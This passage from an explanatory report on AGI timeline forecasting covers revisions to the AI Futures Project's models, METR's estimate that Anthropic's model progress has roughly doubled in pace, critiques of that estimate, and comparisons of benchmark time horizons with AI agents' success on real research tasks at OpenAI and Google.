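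Lifland had revised the model by the time of the critique. His median moved from August 2027 to February 2029 with time-horizon extension and from December 2028 to March 2030 with benchmarks and gaps. His largest change was to account better for diminishing returns, the tendency of each further software improvement to require more research.

The objection about research speed-ups proved the most important. In December 2025 the group added a note to the forecast acknowledging a bug in that part of the code. The bug had moved the median date about nine months earlier. A multiplier of one means normal progress, so only the excess over one should have grown exponentially. The simulation applied the growth to the whole multiplier instead. In the group's example, the multiplier starts at 1.1 and ends at 8.5. Halfway there it should have been 1.87, but the code produced 3.06. With the intended calculation,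 the multiplier could never have fallen below one, so running the simulation backwards would not have produced the strange result for 2022.

### The AI Futures Model

The model that replaced both methods in December 2025 tracks the causes of AI progress instead of only extending a horizon trend over time. Its central quantity is effective compute, the computing power used to train an AI system multiplied by the efficiency of the software. If a company trains with ten times as much computing power and its software becomes three times as efficient, effective compute rises by a factor of 30.

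The model uses METR's data to relate the time horizon to effective compute, then calculates how much effective compute is needed to reach the target horizon for an Automated Coder. It simulates the growth of effective compute from projections of computing power, the number of human researchers and the experiments they can run. In the simulation, AI takes over some of the coding, which speeds up experiments. Faster experiments improve the software and raise effective compute further. Diminishing returns and the limited supply of computing power for experiments weaken this loop.

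The model also continues past the Automated Coder to TED-AI, the group's definition of AGI. That part depends on "research taste", the ability to choose good experiments and learn from them. If only taste improved, each doubling of AI's contribution to research would take about 20% longer than the last with Lifland's median inputs. In 38% of his simulations, the doublings get shorter. The model then converts research ability into general ability, a step the group describes as very rough. Its date for an Automated Coder therefore has more support than its date for TED-AI.

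#### Why the dates moved later

With Lifland's median inputs, the old time-horizon method gave January 2027 for a superhuman coder and the new model gave December 2031. The AI Futures Project attributed about two years of the difference to a smaller boost from AI before full automation, which was partly due to the bug. Projecting slower growth in computing power and staff added about one year, and counting the computing power needed for experiments added about another. Updated inputs, mostly those that govern the time horizon, accounted for the remaining year.

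The group said that changes to the model affected its views more than new evidence did. The medians moved later mainly because the forecasters found problems in their earlier reasoning, but about seven months of the shift came from 80% horizons growing more slowly than they had expected.

The date still depended heavily on the shape of the trend. Kokotajlo preferred superexponential growth, and switching to a plain exponential while keeping his other inputs moved his date for the Automated Coder from 2029 to 2034. If he also replaced his doubling time with the recent one of about four months, the date was 2030. He wasn't sure the other inputs should stay the same, because his target horizon depended partly on the shape he assumed.

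#### Why they moved earlier again

In April 2026 Kokotajlo moved his median forecast for an Automated Coder from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Lifland moved his from early 2032 to mid-2030. The AI Futures Project had switched to METR's new task suite and added three recent models, including Opus 4.6. Kokotajlo shortened his doubling time from 5.5 months to 4, and Lifland shortened his from 5.5 to 4.5. At a constant rate, ten doublings take 15 months less with Kokotajlo's new doubling time.

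Kokotajlo also cut his target horizon from three years to one because Opus 4.6 had impressed him. On a steady trend, this would bring the forecast date forward by about six months. New measurements clearly support the shorter doubling time, at least for the recent past. The lower target also reflects evidence, but there is no rule for how far a forecaster should lower it in response to a good new model.

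In August 2026 the AI Futures Project added two other ways of estimating how capable an Automated Coder must be. Its preferred one uses coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up a programmer's work. A simple version uses three numbers, and Kokotajlo's were a current uplift of 2, a doubling time of five months and an uplift of 20 for an Automated Coder. An uplift of 1 means AI gives no help, so the quantity that doubles is uplift minus one. Going from 1 to 19 takes 4.2 doublings, or about 21 months, which gives a date of roughly May 2028.

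The target matters less here than for the time horizon. The uplift is about 32 in the full model, and using this instead of 20 delays the date by less than four months. Because so few doublings are left, superexponential growth would also bring the date forward by less. The main weakness is the current value, since the estimates Kokotajlo considered ranged from 1.04 to 4. If today's uplift were 1.2, the date would move to about May 2029.

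The other new method uses the annual revenue of the leading AI company. Revenue had grown tenfold for every 15 points on the Epoch Capabilities Index, and the model extends this relationship to the revenue that the forecasters think an Automated Coder would bring. Revenue is easier to observe than uplift, but it also depends on prices and on how much computing power a company devotes to its customers. Anthropic's revenue had been growing about tenfold a year, but the forecasters expected growth to slow and used a current rate of five- to sevenfold.

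The August update combined the three methods, giving uplift the most weight, and its dates were slightly earlier. The group also corrected an approximation that had made its forecasts too early. It had modeled the current pace of progress as the work of people alone, even though AI was already contributing.

### What the data provide and what forecasters decide

Assumptions can be hard to see in a complicated model, so METR tried a much simpler one. *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) reports that the AI Futures Model's conclusions are fairly robust to simplification. The simpler model forecasts 99% automation of AI research and development, which differs from the arrival of an Automated Coder because research and development includes more than programming. Both models use effective compute and include feedback from automation, so their agreement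 doesn't test those assumptions.

METR was most uncertain about how to measure progress in algorithms and how effective compute relates to the share of real tasks that AI can automate. In its tests, stronger diminishing returns and slower automation delayed the date most. Neither depends mainly on METR's horizon data, so longer tasks and more precise measurements alone would not remove most of the uncertainty.

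For most inputs, the data narrow the choice without making it.

| Input | What the data provide | What the forecaster decides |
|---|---|---|
| Current time horizon | An estimate with a wide interval | Which success rate to use |
| Doubling time | Different fits for different periods | Which period will resemble the future |
| Shape of growth | Faster growth since 2024, with several possible causes | Whether doublings will keep getting shorter, and by how much |
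| Current uplift | Studies and staff surveys that disagree | How much to trust each one |
| Horizon, uplift or revenue of an Automated Coder | No direct measurement | The value itself |
| Speed-up of research by future AI | Early signs only | How the speed-up grows and what limits it |

The forecasters then adjust the result for whatever the model leaves out. In December 2025, the model's median for an Automated Coder with Lifland's inputs was late 2030, which he moved to mid-2032 because of possible mistakes and shortages of training data. He had made a similar adjustment to the *AI 2027* model, from December 2028 to 2030, and thought later events had supported it. Kokotajlo kept the model's median but widened the range on both sides. In August 2026, Halstead's version gave a 70% chance of an Automated Coder by January 2030, which he reduced to 60% because the model seemed too confident.

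## Measuring how much AI speeds up AI research

The forecasts with the earliest dates assume that AI will speed up the research that produces better AI. Small differences in this assumption change the dates a lot. Suppose a milestone is four years away at the pace of progress in 2024 and 2025. If progress now runs at 1.9 times that pace and stays there, the milestone is 25 months away. If progress starts at 1.9 times that pace and the pace doubles every year, the milestone is about 16 months away.

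On November 5, 2026, METR published an estimate of the current pace inside Anthropic, with a main benchmark figure of 1.9. Five days later, the AI Futures Project moved its forecasts for a Superhuman AI Researcher (SAR) a year or more earlier, largely because of METR's findings.

### Why faster workers don't make an equally faster laboratory

People measure AI's effect on research in several ways. A worker's uplift is how many times faster they work with AI. A laboratory's acceleration is how many times faster its models improve than they used to. The automation share is the fraction of research tasks that AI leads while people supervise.

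A large uplift can produce a small acceleration. Imagine a research project that takes ten weeks, of which people spend four working and six waiting for experiments to run. If AI makes the people 12 times faster, their four weeks shrink to about two days, but the project still takes more than six weeks. It finishes only 1.6 times as fast. In general, if people's work takes up a share *s* of the time and AI speeds it up by a factor *u*, the whole project speeds up by

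1 ÷ (1 − *s* + *s* ÷ *u*).

Models improve through research, but also because companies train them with more computing power each year. Suppose that half of past progress came from research and half from larger training runs, which keep growing at their old rate. Faster research then speeds up only half of the progress. The table uses these invented shares, with *s* at 40%.

| Worker's uplift | Pace of research | Overall pace of progress |
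|---|---|---|
| 1.3 times | 1.10 times | 1.05 times |
| 2 times | 1.25 times | 1.13 times |
| 7 times | 1.52 times | 1.26 times |
| 12 times | 1.58 times | 1.29 times |
| Unlimited | 1.67 times | 1.33 times |

Raising the uplift from 7 to 12 barely matters here, because the researchers already spend almost all their time waiting. The example is too pessimistic in assuming that researchers keep doing the same work in the same proportions. Faster researchers can run different experiments, analyse them better or stop the bad ones sooner. One Anthropic researcher told METR that people used to skip some experiments because each idea took a day or two to implement, and that they now try far more ideas.

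Uplift is also hard to define because having AI changes what work a company does. For this reason, a commenter on Redwood Research's blog called "fraction of work done by AIs" a relatively useless measure. An alternative is to measure the change in the human workforce that would have the same effect as the AI. Serial labour acceleration is the factor by which every researcher would have to speed up, and parallel labour acceleration is the factor by which the number of researchers would have to grow. The serial figure is usually smaller, because doubling the number of researchers usually speeds up research less than doubling each researcher's speed.

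Data on how much code people write give only an indirect estimate of how much AI speeds up research. Anthropic reported that in the second quarter of 2026 its contributors merged eight times as much code per day as in 2021 to 2024. In a personal note that July, METR's Thomas Kwa (2026) worked out what this implied for researchers, whose job is only partly coding. Every economic model he tried gave an uplift above 2 from coding agents alone, if each line of code was as good and as concise as before 2025. Some of his METR colleagues disagreed, and Claude had checked the mathematics but no other person had. The assumption about the code is the easiest part to doubt. If AI writes twice as many lines to do the same job, eight times as much code represents only four times as much work.

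Companies also ask their staff how much AI speeds up their work. METR (2026) criticized this method in May, in its review of an earlier Anthropic risk report that relied on a staff survey. It objected to the survey's sample size, coarse questions and framing, and cited its own earlier research on how hard it is to get calibrated answers about AI's effect on people's work.

### METR's estimate for Anthropic

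METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) covers work from August 12 to October 29. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the METR staff involved were equivalent to about two and a half full-time people. They held about 15 interviews and studied data on benchmark scores, training compute, headcount, spending on AI agents and the efficiency of Anthropic's algorithms, but did not test the unreleased models themselves. METR took no payment, although Anthropic gave it free use of its models, mostly for data analysis.

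The main measure was AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. METR found that scores for Anthropic's models had grown since October 2025 at 1.9 times the earlier rate, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. At that rate, Anthropic makes about as much progress in one year as it previously made in two.

METR also used evidence it could not publish in reaching its overall judgment. Most of the team concluded that by October 2026 Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. They would not have been surprised if the true figure were closer to 1.3 or 3 times as fast.

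The wider range, 1.1 to 2.9, is the better one to quote. Brinsa (2026) explains in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* that the interval of 1.5 to 2.8 covers only the uncertainty in each model's score, not the choice of models or the assumed spread of difficulty among the tasks. The wider range comes from trying other assumptions about difficulty, most of which fitted the data about equally well. These assumptions matter because the index has no natural unit. If the hardest tasks are further apart in difficulty than the method assumes, the newest models have improved more than their scores suggest. If those tasks are closer together, part of the measured acceleration comes from the scale.

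*AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) notes that including other developers' models lowers the estimate from 1.9 to 1.4. METR suggested that the index may have understated Anthropic's earlier progress, or that Anthropic may tune its models less to benchmarks than its competitors do. If the index did understate that progress, 1.9 is too high even for Anthropic.

METR itself listed a possibly slow baseline among the reasons it might have overestimated the acceleration. The baseline period began in March 2024, about when progress on Epoch AI's public index sped up, so it was not slow for the field as a whole. The concern is therefore that Anthropic was behind in those years and has since caught up. A company improves faster than usual while it catches up, and extrapolating that rate would give dates that are too early.

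#### What the unreleased models add

The estimate depends on models that outsiders cannot use. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* lists three, which METR calls Model 2, Model 3 and Model 4. Anthropic finished training them between July and October 2026. METR could place an unreleased model on the timeline by when most Anthropic employees got access to it.

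Anthropic's unreleased models make a lasting change in its rate of progress more plausible, as Mowshowitz argues in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (RSI is recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems improve their successors). The public models alone could also fit a single jump, with Claude Mythos Preview, and otherwise progress at the old rate. Anthropic's technical report on its Haiku 5.5 model had given an acceleration of 1.7. METR's figure is higher because it includes newer models, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026).

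The result surprised close observers. Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 during the year, and METR's own team had not expected a substantial one. METR had also reasoned that diminishing returns and the reliance on growing computing power made a large acceleration unlikely without a big increase in other inputs. Before METR's study, Todd judged in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that AI had made researchers noticeably more productive, but probably not enough to speed up progress much. With the invented shares above, even an unlimited uplift gives a speed-up of only 1.33. If METR's estimate is about right, either experiments hold research back less than in that example, or something other than uplift has also increased.

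#### How much of the acceleration is due to AI

METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the acceleration. It guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the acceleration by October 2026, although other causes had probably played a large part in late 2025. Anthropic's own staff disagreed about the figure, and one employee thought hiring was probably the largest factor. A new training method can also raise the growth rate of the whole field, as happened with reasoning models.

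Staff polls gave much larger estimates. In informal votes on Slack, employees used emoji reactions to report how much faster the best internal model made their own work. The October average was about 12 times, double what staff had reported a few months earlier for Claude Mythos 5. METR treated the polls as very weak evidence because people answered with little effort and individual productivity isn't the same as the company's rate of progress. In the example above, an individual uplift of 12 times is compatible with an overall pace of only 1.3 times.

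The evidence also covers only part of AI research. The index consists mainly of tasks with answers that are easy to check, and METR was less certain about improvement on broader, vaguer tasks. People at Anthropic told METR that AI sped up research mostly by assisting them, with some signs that it would soon contribute more on its own. METR also noted that the estimate might be too low, because some growth rates had recently risen again and the index had at times risen more slowly than the models' practical effects.

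Readers can check very little of this. Under its agreement with METR, Anthropic could remove any non-public information, and it removed most of the evidence METR found most informative. METR acknowledged that the public therefore has to rely on its judgment more than is ideal. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, accepted this criticism in a statement quoted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He said the details were commercially sensitive and could show other companies how to go faster. He also said Anthropic planned to publish its own analysis within weeks, and that many of METR's conclusions matched his own.

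The redactions matter more because Anthropic's earlier public account was less alarming than its private one. In August the company said publicly that AI was speeding up its research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". According to Brinsa, the company's central estimate in the private version was just below 2, and it considered this more likely too high than too low but still thought a factor above 2 was plausible. METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of the indicators in that version. KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* quotes METR as saying that the public report "overall understates the level of acceleration".

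In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risks from Anthropic's July models were low, but thought those models might already have crossed the company's early-warning threshold. A plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times is too wide to settle whether research has become twice as fast. A forecast about such a threshold should specify the index, the models and the baseline period in advance.

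### The share of research that AI leads

Anthropic publishes its own automation index. In a September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development, it estimated that Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development in August, up from less than 1% in February, though people still supervised that work. Anthropic used its own models to rate the tasks, so errors in the models' judgment could affect the estimate.

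The index doesn't directly measure the rate of progress. If AI did 26% of the work instantly and left the rest unchanged, research would go 1.35 times as fast (1 ÷ 0.74). The true effect could be larger, because AI also helps with work that people lead. It could be smaller if Claude leads mostly short tasks, or experiments that nobody would have bothered to run before. Those extra experiments would raise Claude's share even if people did as much work as before.

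The index rose from 1% to 26% in six months. A straight line through those two values reaches 100% around February 2028, while an S-curve reaches 92% by February 2027. Two observations are too few to show which extrapolation is right. The remaining tasks, such as deciding which research direction to pursue, may also be the hardest to automate, in which case both would be too fast.

Extrapolating from Anthropic's data, Todd projected that Claude would lead the company's research in mid-2027, and thought nearly full automation plausible by the end of that year. Neither would necessarily mean that a SAR exists, which requires that a company prefer its automated researchers alone to a team of the world's best human researchers without AI.

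### How the AI Futures Project arrived at 2027

The project's new forecast starts from METR's estimate. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) calculated that AI alone had made progress 1.7 times as fast as in the past. This is roughly 1 plus 80% of the extra 0.9 in METR's benchmark figure of 1.9. They noted that this put actual progress five months ahead of the *AI 2027* scenario.

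They also stressed that speeding up overall progress by a factor of 1.7 is a much bigger change than making each employee 1.7 times as productive. In the bottleneck example, for instance, an uplift of 2 raised overall progress by only 13%.

Before METR's study, Kokotajlo's forecasts were the earliest in the group, with a 50% chance of a SAR before 2029. His version of the AI Futures Model, updated in August, gave less than a 4% chance that AI would be speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7 or more in November 2026. The group responded with several simple extrapolations and a revised use of the model.

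| Method | Date for a SAR |
|---|---|
| Extend the recent growth of AI's research taste in a straight line | July or September 2027 |
| Extend the uplift that staff report, assuming exponential growth | Mid-2028 |
| Extend Anthropic's automation levels | Late 2027 |
| Extend the growth in uplift per point on the Epoch Capabilities Index | July or December 2027 |
| A simple model by the researcher Tom Davidson | Sometime in 2027, if better software alone can keep the feedback going |
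| The AI Futures Model, restricted to runs that match METR's estimate | February 2027 |

The straight-line method does not assume that progress will speed up further. It gives an early date only because the recent pace is higher than the group had believed. The forecasters get one date using single values for the inputs and another allowing for uncertainty. The two dates are July and September, but the forecasters do not specify in their summary which is which.

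The last method reuses the simulations from the older forecasts but keeps only the runs in which AI was speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7 in November 2026. The median date for a SAR in those runs was February 2027. When the group also required a speed-up of 1.2 in May 2026, the dates moved later, because the speed-up in the remaining runs was growing more slowly than in most of the others.

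This is a sensible way to update a model, but it works best when the model's prediction was close to what happened. Here the selected runs come from the far end of the distribution. In the typical selected run, AI already had the research taste of a median human researcher by September 2026, which is hard to reconcile with Anthropic staff telling METR that AI mostly assisted people. The model may have reached the right speed-up for the wrong reason, in which case the selected runs would not be a good guide to 2027. Lifland and colleagues looked for what had gone wrong in the model but reached no strong conclusions.

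METR's estimate, the staff polls and the automation levels are all based on one company, Anthropic, so a mistake about it would affect most of the dates in the table. The method that relies most directly on staff reports gives the latest date, even though such reports probably overstate uplift.

From these results and their own judgment, all the forecasters concluded that a SAR would probably arrive in 2027. They gave a 35% to 65% chance that TED-AI, their version of AGI, would arrive before 2028. Both forecasts assume no substantial deliberate slowdown. That assumption matters more than it did a year earlier, because Amodei called for a slowdown in September and OpenAI, Google DeepMind and SpaceXAI supported him, according to the Indian Express. The group published quickly because it thought the subject was urgent. It warned that the modelling might contain errors, but thought they were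 very unlikely to change the main conclusions.

Mowshowitz agreed with the direction of the change but not its size. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, he put the chance of a SAR in 2027 somewhat below 50%. Barring a slowdown, he would be surprised, though not shocked, if nothing close to one existed by the end of 2028. He also argued that companies' earlier statements should already have changed forecasters' dates, so some of the sudden change in November was overdue.

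### Tadepalli's objections

Karthik Tadepalli (2026) challenged the new forecast on November 22 in *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027*. He had previously written an explainer that largely accepted METR's findings, but had become less comfortable with that position.

He objects to the TED-AI forecast because METR studied only the automation of AI research. TED-AI has to match top experts at virtually everything, and many people with late forecasts think that going from a SAR to TED-AI requires data from fields outside AI, which faster AI research cannot supply. METR's study contains no evidence about that step. The objection is strong, but it does not affect the forecast for a SAR. It applies to the part of the AI Futures Model that the group itself had called very rough.

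Tadepalli's other main objection, which also concerns the SAR date, is that METR ruled out faster growth in the computing power used for training but not in the computing power used for experiments. He used a model by Greenblatt to estimate that if experimental compute grew to twice its trend level, overall progress would be 1.24 times as fast without any help from AI. He thinks such growth is likely, because a company whose researchers become more productive has good reason to give them more computing power.

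If AI uplift led the company to buy the extra computing power, part of that computing power's effect is still indirectly due to AI. The difference between this indirect effect and AI's direct effect matters for a forecast because more productive AI can be copied at little cost, while computing power for experiments depends on chips and money and may not keep growing so fast.

#### Is a sevenfold uplift believable?

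In an explainer, Tadepalli put a serial labour acceleration of 7 into Greenblatt's model and got an overall speed-up of about 1.6, close to what METR attributed to AI. He later calculated that an uplift of 7 would mean Anthropic would rather fire 98% of its researchers, or lose 91% of its experimental compute, than give up its best AI models. He doubted that the company's researchers would agree with either statement.

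If doubling everyone's speed is worth as much as having four times as many people, an uplift of 7 is worth 49 times the headcount (7²). A company with the AI could then do as well with about 2% of its staff, which fits the 98% figure.

OpenAI asked its own researchers what they would give up to use the best current AI instead of GPT-5.2. Tadepalli reports that the median researcher would give up 30% of the team's computing power or 40% of its headcount. If the AI makes up for losing 40% of the staff, it is worth a factor of 1.67 (1/0.6) in headcount, and taking the square root gives an uplift of about 1.3. In Greenblatt's model, an uplift of 1.3 speeds up overall progress by a factor of only 1.10 to 1.12. Tadepalli expects the true uplift to be higher than 1.3, but not much higher.

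Asking people what they would trade is better than an emoji poll because it makes them think about what they would give up. Tadepalli suggests that people may say they are 12 times as productive when they would never claim to be 1,100% more productive. But the survey compares the newest AI with GPT-5.2, which was already useful to researchers, so it leaves out their earlier gains. It also covers a different company. An uplift of 1.3 is therefore probably a low estimate for the question METR asked.

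If the effects of his two main explanations multiply, doubled experimental compute (a factor of 1.24) and an AI uplift of 1.3 (a factor of 1.12) together give an acceleration of roughly 1.4. This matches METR's estimate with all developers included and is close to the low end of its overall range, but it is well below 1.9. To reach 1.9, AI uplift would have to contribute a factor of about 1.5 on top of the extra compute, which in Greenblatt's model requires an uplift not far below 7. The disagreement therefore depends heavily on whether Anthropic's acceleration is nearer 1.4 or 1.9, and most of the evidence that could help decide this is redacted.

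Tadepalli also pointed to Google DeepMind, whose new Gemini models had caught up with those of competitors that supposedly had much better internal AI. If internal AI determined who was ahead, he argued, DeepMind should have fallen further behind. He conceded that DeepMind's internal models might still be weaker. The comparison suggests that other factors can still outweigh AI uplift, but it is little evidence of whether all the leading companies are speeding up together.

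### Whether the feedback can sustain itself

A 1.9-fold acceleration of AI research makes the forecast dates earlier even if it never rises again. The most dramatic forecasts also require each improvement in AI to make the next one come sooner. This happens only if better AI speeds up research more than diminishing returns slow it down.

Suppose AI does all the research, computing power stays fixed, and each doubling of software efficiency requires *m* times as much research as the one before. Each doubling also lets the same computers do twice as much research per month, so the next doubling takes *m* ÷ 2 times as long as the last.

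| Research needed, compared with the last doubling | Time for the next doubling |
|---|---|
| 1.6 times | 20% shorter |
| 2 times | The same |
| 2.4 times | 20% longer |

When *m* is below 2, progress keeps accelerating even if computing power stays fixed, which forecasters call a software-only singularity. Davidson's date in 2027 applies only in this case. When *m* is above 2, automation still speeds up progress, but the effect fades unless computing power also grows.

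METR's main figure isn't enough to work out *m*, because many combinations of uplift, hiring and experimental compute could produce the same acceleration. The calculation also leaves out experiments that take the same time to run however capable the AI is. As long as people do part of the research, their work also slows the feedback, as in the bottleneck example.

METR looked for limits in algorithms, training compute, experimental compute and data, and saw no evidence of a significant limit that would prevent further progress in the next 12 months. It concluded that even faster acceleration was a significant risk. It was not confident in this assessment because its understanding of the bottlenecks had changed several times as Anthropic provided more detail. Anthropic redacted the bottleneck analysis from the public version.

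## Checking benchmark trends against real work

METR's estimate for Anthropic relies mostly on tasks whose answers are easy to check. If success on these tasks is a good measure of ability at work, AI systems that improve on them should also improve at real work that takes people about as long. To test this, an employer would have to record which tasks its AI systems attempted, how long each would have taken a person, and whether the AI succeeded.

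There are good reasons to expect a gap between benchmark results and real work. Todd gives the example of getting a shelf installed, which involves deciding where to put it, choosing a design, hiring a contractor, agreeing on a price and checking the work. He thinks current AI is very bad at all of this. In *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, Timothy B. Lee (2026) adds that goals at work often change during a project, and that people may disagree afterwards about whether the result is good. In *Against the METR graph*, Witkin quotes METR's own list of differences between its tasks and real ones. For instance, none of METR's tasks involves dealing with other agents, and very few punish mistakes.

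METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) already noted that AI systems could not reliably do even fairly low-skilled computer work, such as remote executive assistance, and that the link between longer horizons and real-world impact was unclear. 80,000 Hours' *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?* lists the gap between clean and messy work as one of the four biggest unresolved questions in AGI forecasting. It describes attempts to study the gap by having AI run simulated vending machines, or a real cafe and shop. These experiments can show what goes wrong, but their results are hard to compare with a time horizon. The AI companies' records of their own work allow a closer comparison.

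### Naam's comparison

OpenAI published detailed records of this kind in September 2026 and updated them in November. Google DeepMind released a similar chart, for a single period, with its Gemini 4 Argon model. In November, Naam used these data in *The Real World vs the Graphs* to argue that benchmark trends greatly exaggerate what AI can do at work.

He estimated the 80% horizon on each company's own tasks and compared it with the horizon predicted from the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). The prediction uses a rule of thumb that the 80% horizon on METR's tasks doubles with every five points on the index. The last column of the table is calculated from the other two.

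| Company | 80% horizon on its own tasks | Ratio of benchmark horizon to this | Implied benchmark horizon |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 16 minutes, after an adjustment | 33 | About 9 hours |
| Google | About 9 minutes | 41 | About 6 hours |

Naam calculates that the original *AI 2027* scenario was too high by a factor of more than 100.

If a gap of this size stayed constant, it would delay a forecast date by only about 20 months, because a factor of 33 is about five doublings at four months each. Naam accepts this arithmetic but argues that the gap is widening. By his estimate, OpenAI's 80% horizon grew much more slowly between June and October than METR's trend or *AI 2027* would predict. If that continued, a date based on the benchmark trend would be wrong by more than 20 months, and the error would keep growing.

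### How OpenAI sampled and timed the work

OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The view inside OpenAI* (2026), the September report, describes how OpenAI used an AI classifier to review the tasks that researchers had given to coding agents, which are AI systems that write and run code. The classifier estimated how long each task would have taken a person and looked for evidence of whether the agent had succeeded. OpenAI left out tasks with uncertain outcomes and any data point with fewer than 50 sessions or 50 users. It counted anyone in the research organization as a researcher, including managers and people who build infrastructure.

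The November update, OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier*, gives these success rates.

| Estimated human time | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |

Naam set his figure of 16 minutes higher than OpenAI's data imply because some tasks were probably ambiguous or impossible, and because some failures came from faults in the agents' tools.

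The two OpenAI reports shouldn't be read as one series. Naam notes that the method changed between them, and they also seem to count success differently. In September, a task could count as successful even if a person had stepped in, whereas OpenAI describes the tasks in the November figures as ones that agents completed on their own.

Leaving out tasks with uncertain outcomes probably makes the agents look better. These tasks are more likely to be vague, and benchmarks also omit vague tasks. Even OpenAI's data therefore cover the more clearly defined part of its work.

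### Two ways of counting human time

Part of Naam's gap may come from METR and OpenAI measuring human time differently. METR's times come from people new to each project, who took 5 to 18 times longer than METR's own staff in a small comparison. OpenAI uses a classifier to estimate how long "a human" would take, but doesn't specify how well that person knows the project.

If the classifier's time estimates are for an OpenAI researcher, a fair comparison would first divide the nine-hour benchmark horizon by 5 to 18. That gives 29 to 106 minutes, only about two to seven times OpenAI's 16 minutes. Naam puts this effect at up to tenfold, which would leave a factor of about 3.3. If the estimates are for a newcomer instead, the whole factor of 33 remains.

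The classifier could also consistently underestimate how long tasks take humans, as the time estimates for SWE-bench Verified did. If so, the agents' horizon is longer than 16 minutes.

The nine-hour figure is itself uncertain because it comes from the ECI rather than from a test. The longest 80% horizon that Naam shows from METR's chart is four hours, for Claude Mythos Preview, so the rule of thumb has to hold for about one more doubling than the data cover. A five-point error on the ECI would halve or double the result.

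Some forecasters had already allowed for a large gap between benchmark tasks and real work. Lifland's two targets for a superhuman coder, ten years on METR's tasks and six months on a company's real work, differ by a factor of 20. If the horizon doubles every four months, replacing that factor with Naam's 33 would delay the date by about three months. The gap is a much bigger problem for someone who applies METR's horizon directly to real work, for instance by assuming that an AI with a one-month horizon can do an employee's work for a month.

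### Whether the gap is widening

OpenAI's published success rates allow a rough check of Naam's claim about growth. Two success rates at different task lengths determine METR's curve. The calculation below places each of OpenAI's task-length bands at its geometric midpoint, about 2.8 and 5.7 hours.

| Horizon on OpenAI's tasks | March 2026 | October 2026 | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 51 minutes | 133 minutes | 5 months |
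| 80% | 13 minutes | 16 minutes | 19 months |

The 80% horizon barely moved, which supports Naam. But the 50% horizon grew almost as fast as METR's recent trend. Whether real work is falling behind the benchmark therefore depends on the success rate. (The match with Naam's 16 minutes is partly luck, since his figure includes an upward adjustment.)

The 80% row is also very sensitive to small errors, because it describes tasks far shorter than two hours, where these data begin. If the October success rate for the longer tasks had been 33% instead of 35%, the 80% horizon would be 24 minutes and its doubling time less than eight months. At 37%, the 80% horizon would be under ten minutes, shorter than in March. The same changes leave the 50% horizon between 126 and 139 minutes. Naam's own estimate should be steadier because OpenAI's charts cover more than two bands, but that estimate covers only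 June to October, when even a horizon with a four-month doubling time would double only once.

Impossible tasks could also hold down the 80% horizon. Suppose one request in ten can't be done by anyone, perhaps because the researcher's idea doesn't work. An agent then has to succeed on 89% of the possible tasks to reach 80% overall. With the October curve, this divides the 80% horizon by almost three, but the 50% horizon by only 1.4. As agents improve, a larger share of their failures will come from impossible requests, and the 80% horizon will rise more slowly than ability. Naam adjusted for this, but it's hard to know how many requests were impossible, and the right adjustment depends on that number.

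*AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) cites a report by The Information that METR's November update puts GPT-6 Astra's horizon at about a working week, with a doubling time of 3.6 months. If this is a 50% horizon, as METR's headline figures usually are, it is about 18 times the 133 minutes estimated for OpenAI's tasks at the same success rate, which matches the top of the range METR found between newcomers and its own staff.

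The evidence that the gap is large is therefore stronger than the evidence that it is widening. Naam's choice of 80% is still reasonable for a forecast about replacing people, since an employer would be unlikely to replace its programmers with a system that failed half the time.

### Which tasks researchers hand over

METR gives every model the same tasks, but OpenAI's researchers choose which tasks to give their agents. Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la mitad de las tareas de investigación* (2026) reports OpenAI's warning that part of the improvement may come from changes in what researchers delegate.

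Researchers' choice of which work to give agents could distort the trend in either direction. Researchers who learn what agents do well may send them more of that work, which would raise the success rate even if the models had not improved. Researchers who trust the agents more may also give them harder and vaguer work, and the success rate would then understate the improvement. OpenAI reported in September that its staff were delegating more high-level and longer tasks.

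Results vary widely by kind of work. OpenAI reported the rates in the table in its November update, and TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* and the Russian technology site iXBT's *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026) also reported them. Some of the categories are broader than others.

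| Kind of work | Agents' success rate |
|---|---|
| Monitoring training runs | 79% |
| Answering technical questions | 72% |
| Communication | 69% |
| Analysis | 58% |
| Building research infrastructure | 43% |
| Launching training runs | 35% |
| Creating environments for training and testing models | 29% |
| Writing code for running and serving models | 25% |

A shift towards easier work could account for much of an apparent gain. If a team's tasks were half monitoring and half serving code, its agents would succeed 52% of the time. If monitoring rose to three-quarters of the tasks, the figure would be about 66%, even though the agents were no better. This may have happened at OpenAI. In its September report, OpenAI singled out technical help and monitoring runs as uses of agents that had grown notably since January, and these have the two highest success rates in the table.

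OpenAI could separate the two effects by keeping a sample of old requests and running each new model on it. The sample would gradually become dated, but the tasks, like those on a benchmark, would stay the same while the models changed. Without such a test, the rise from 23% to 46% is good evidence that agents do more of the work researchers give them, but weaker evidence of how quickly the agents improved.

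### The research intern

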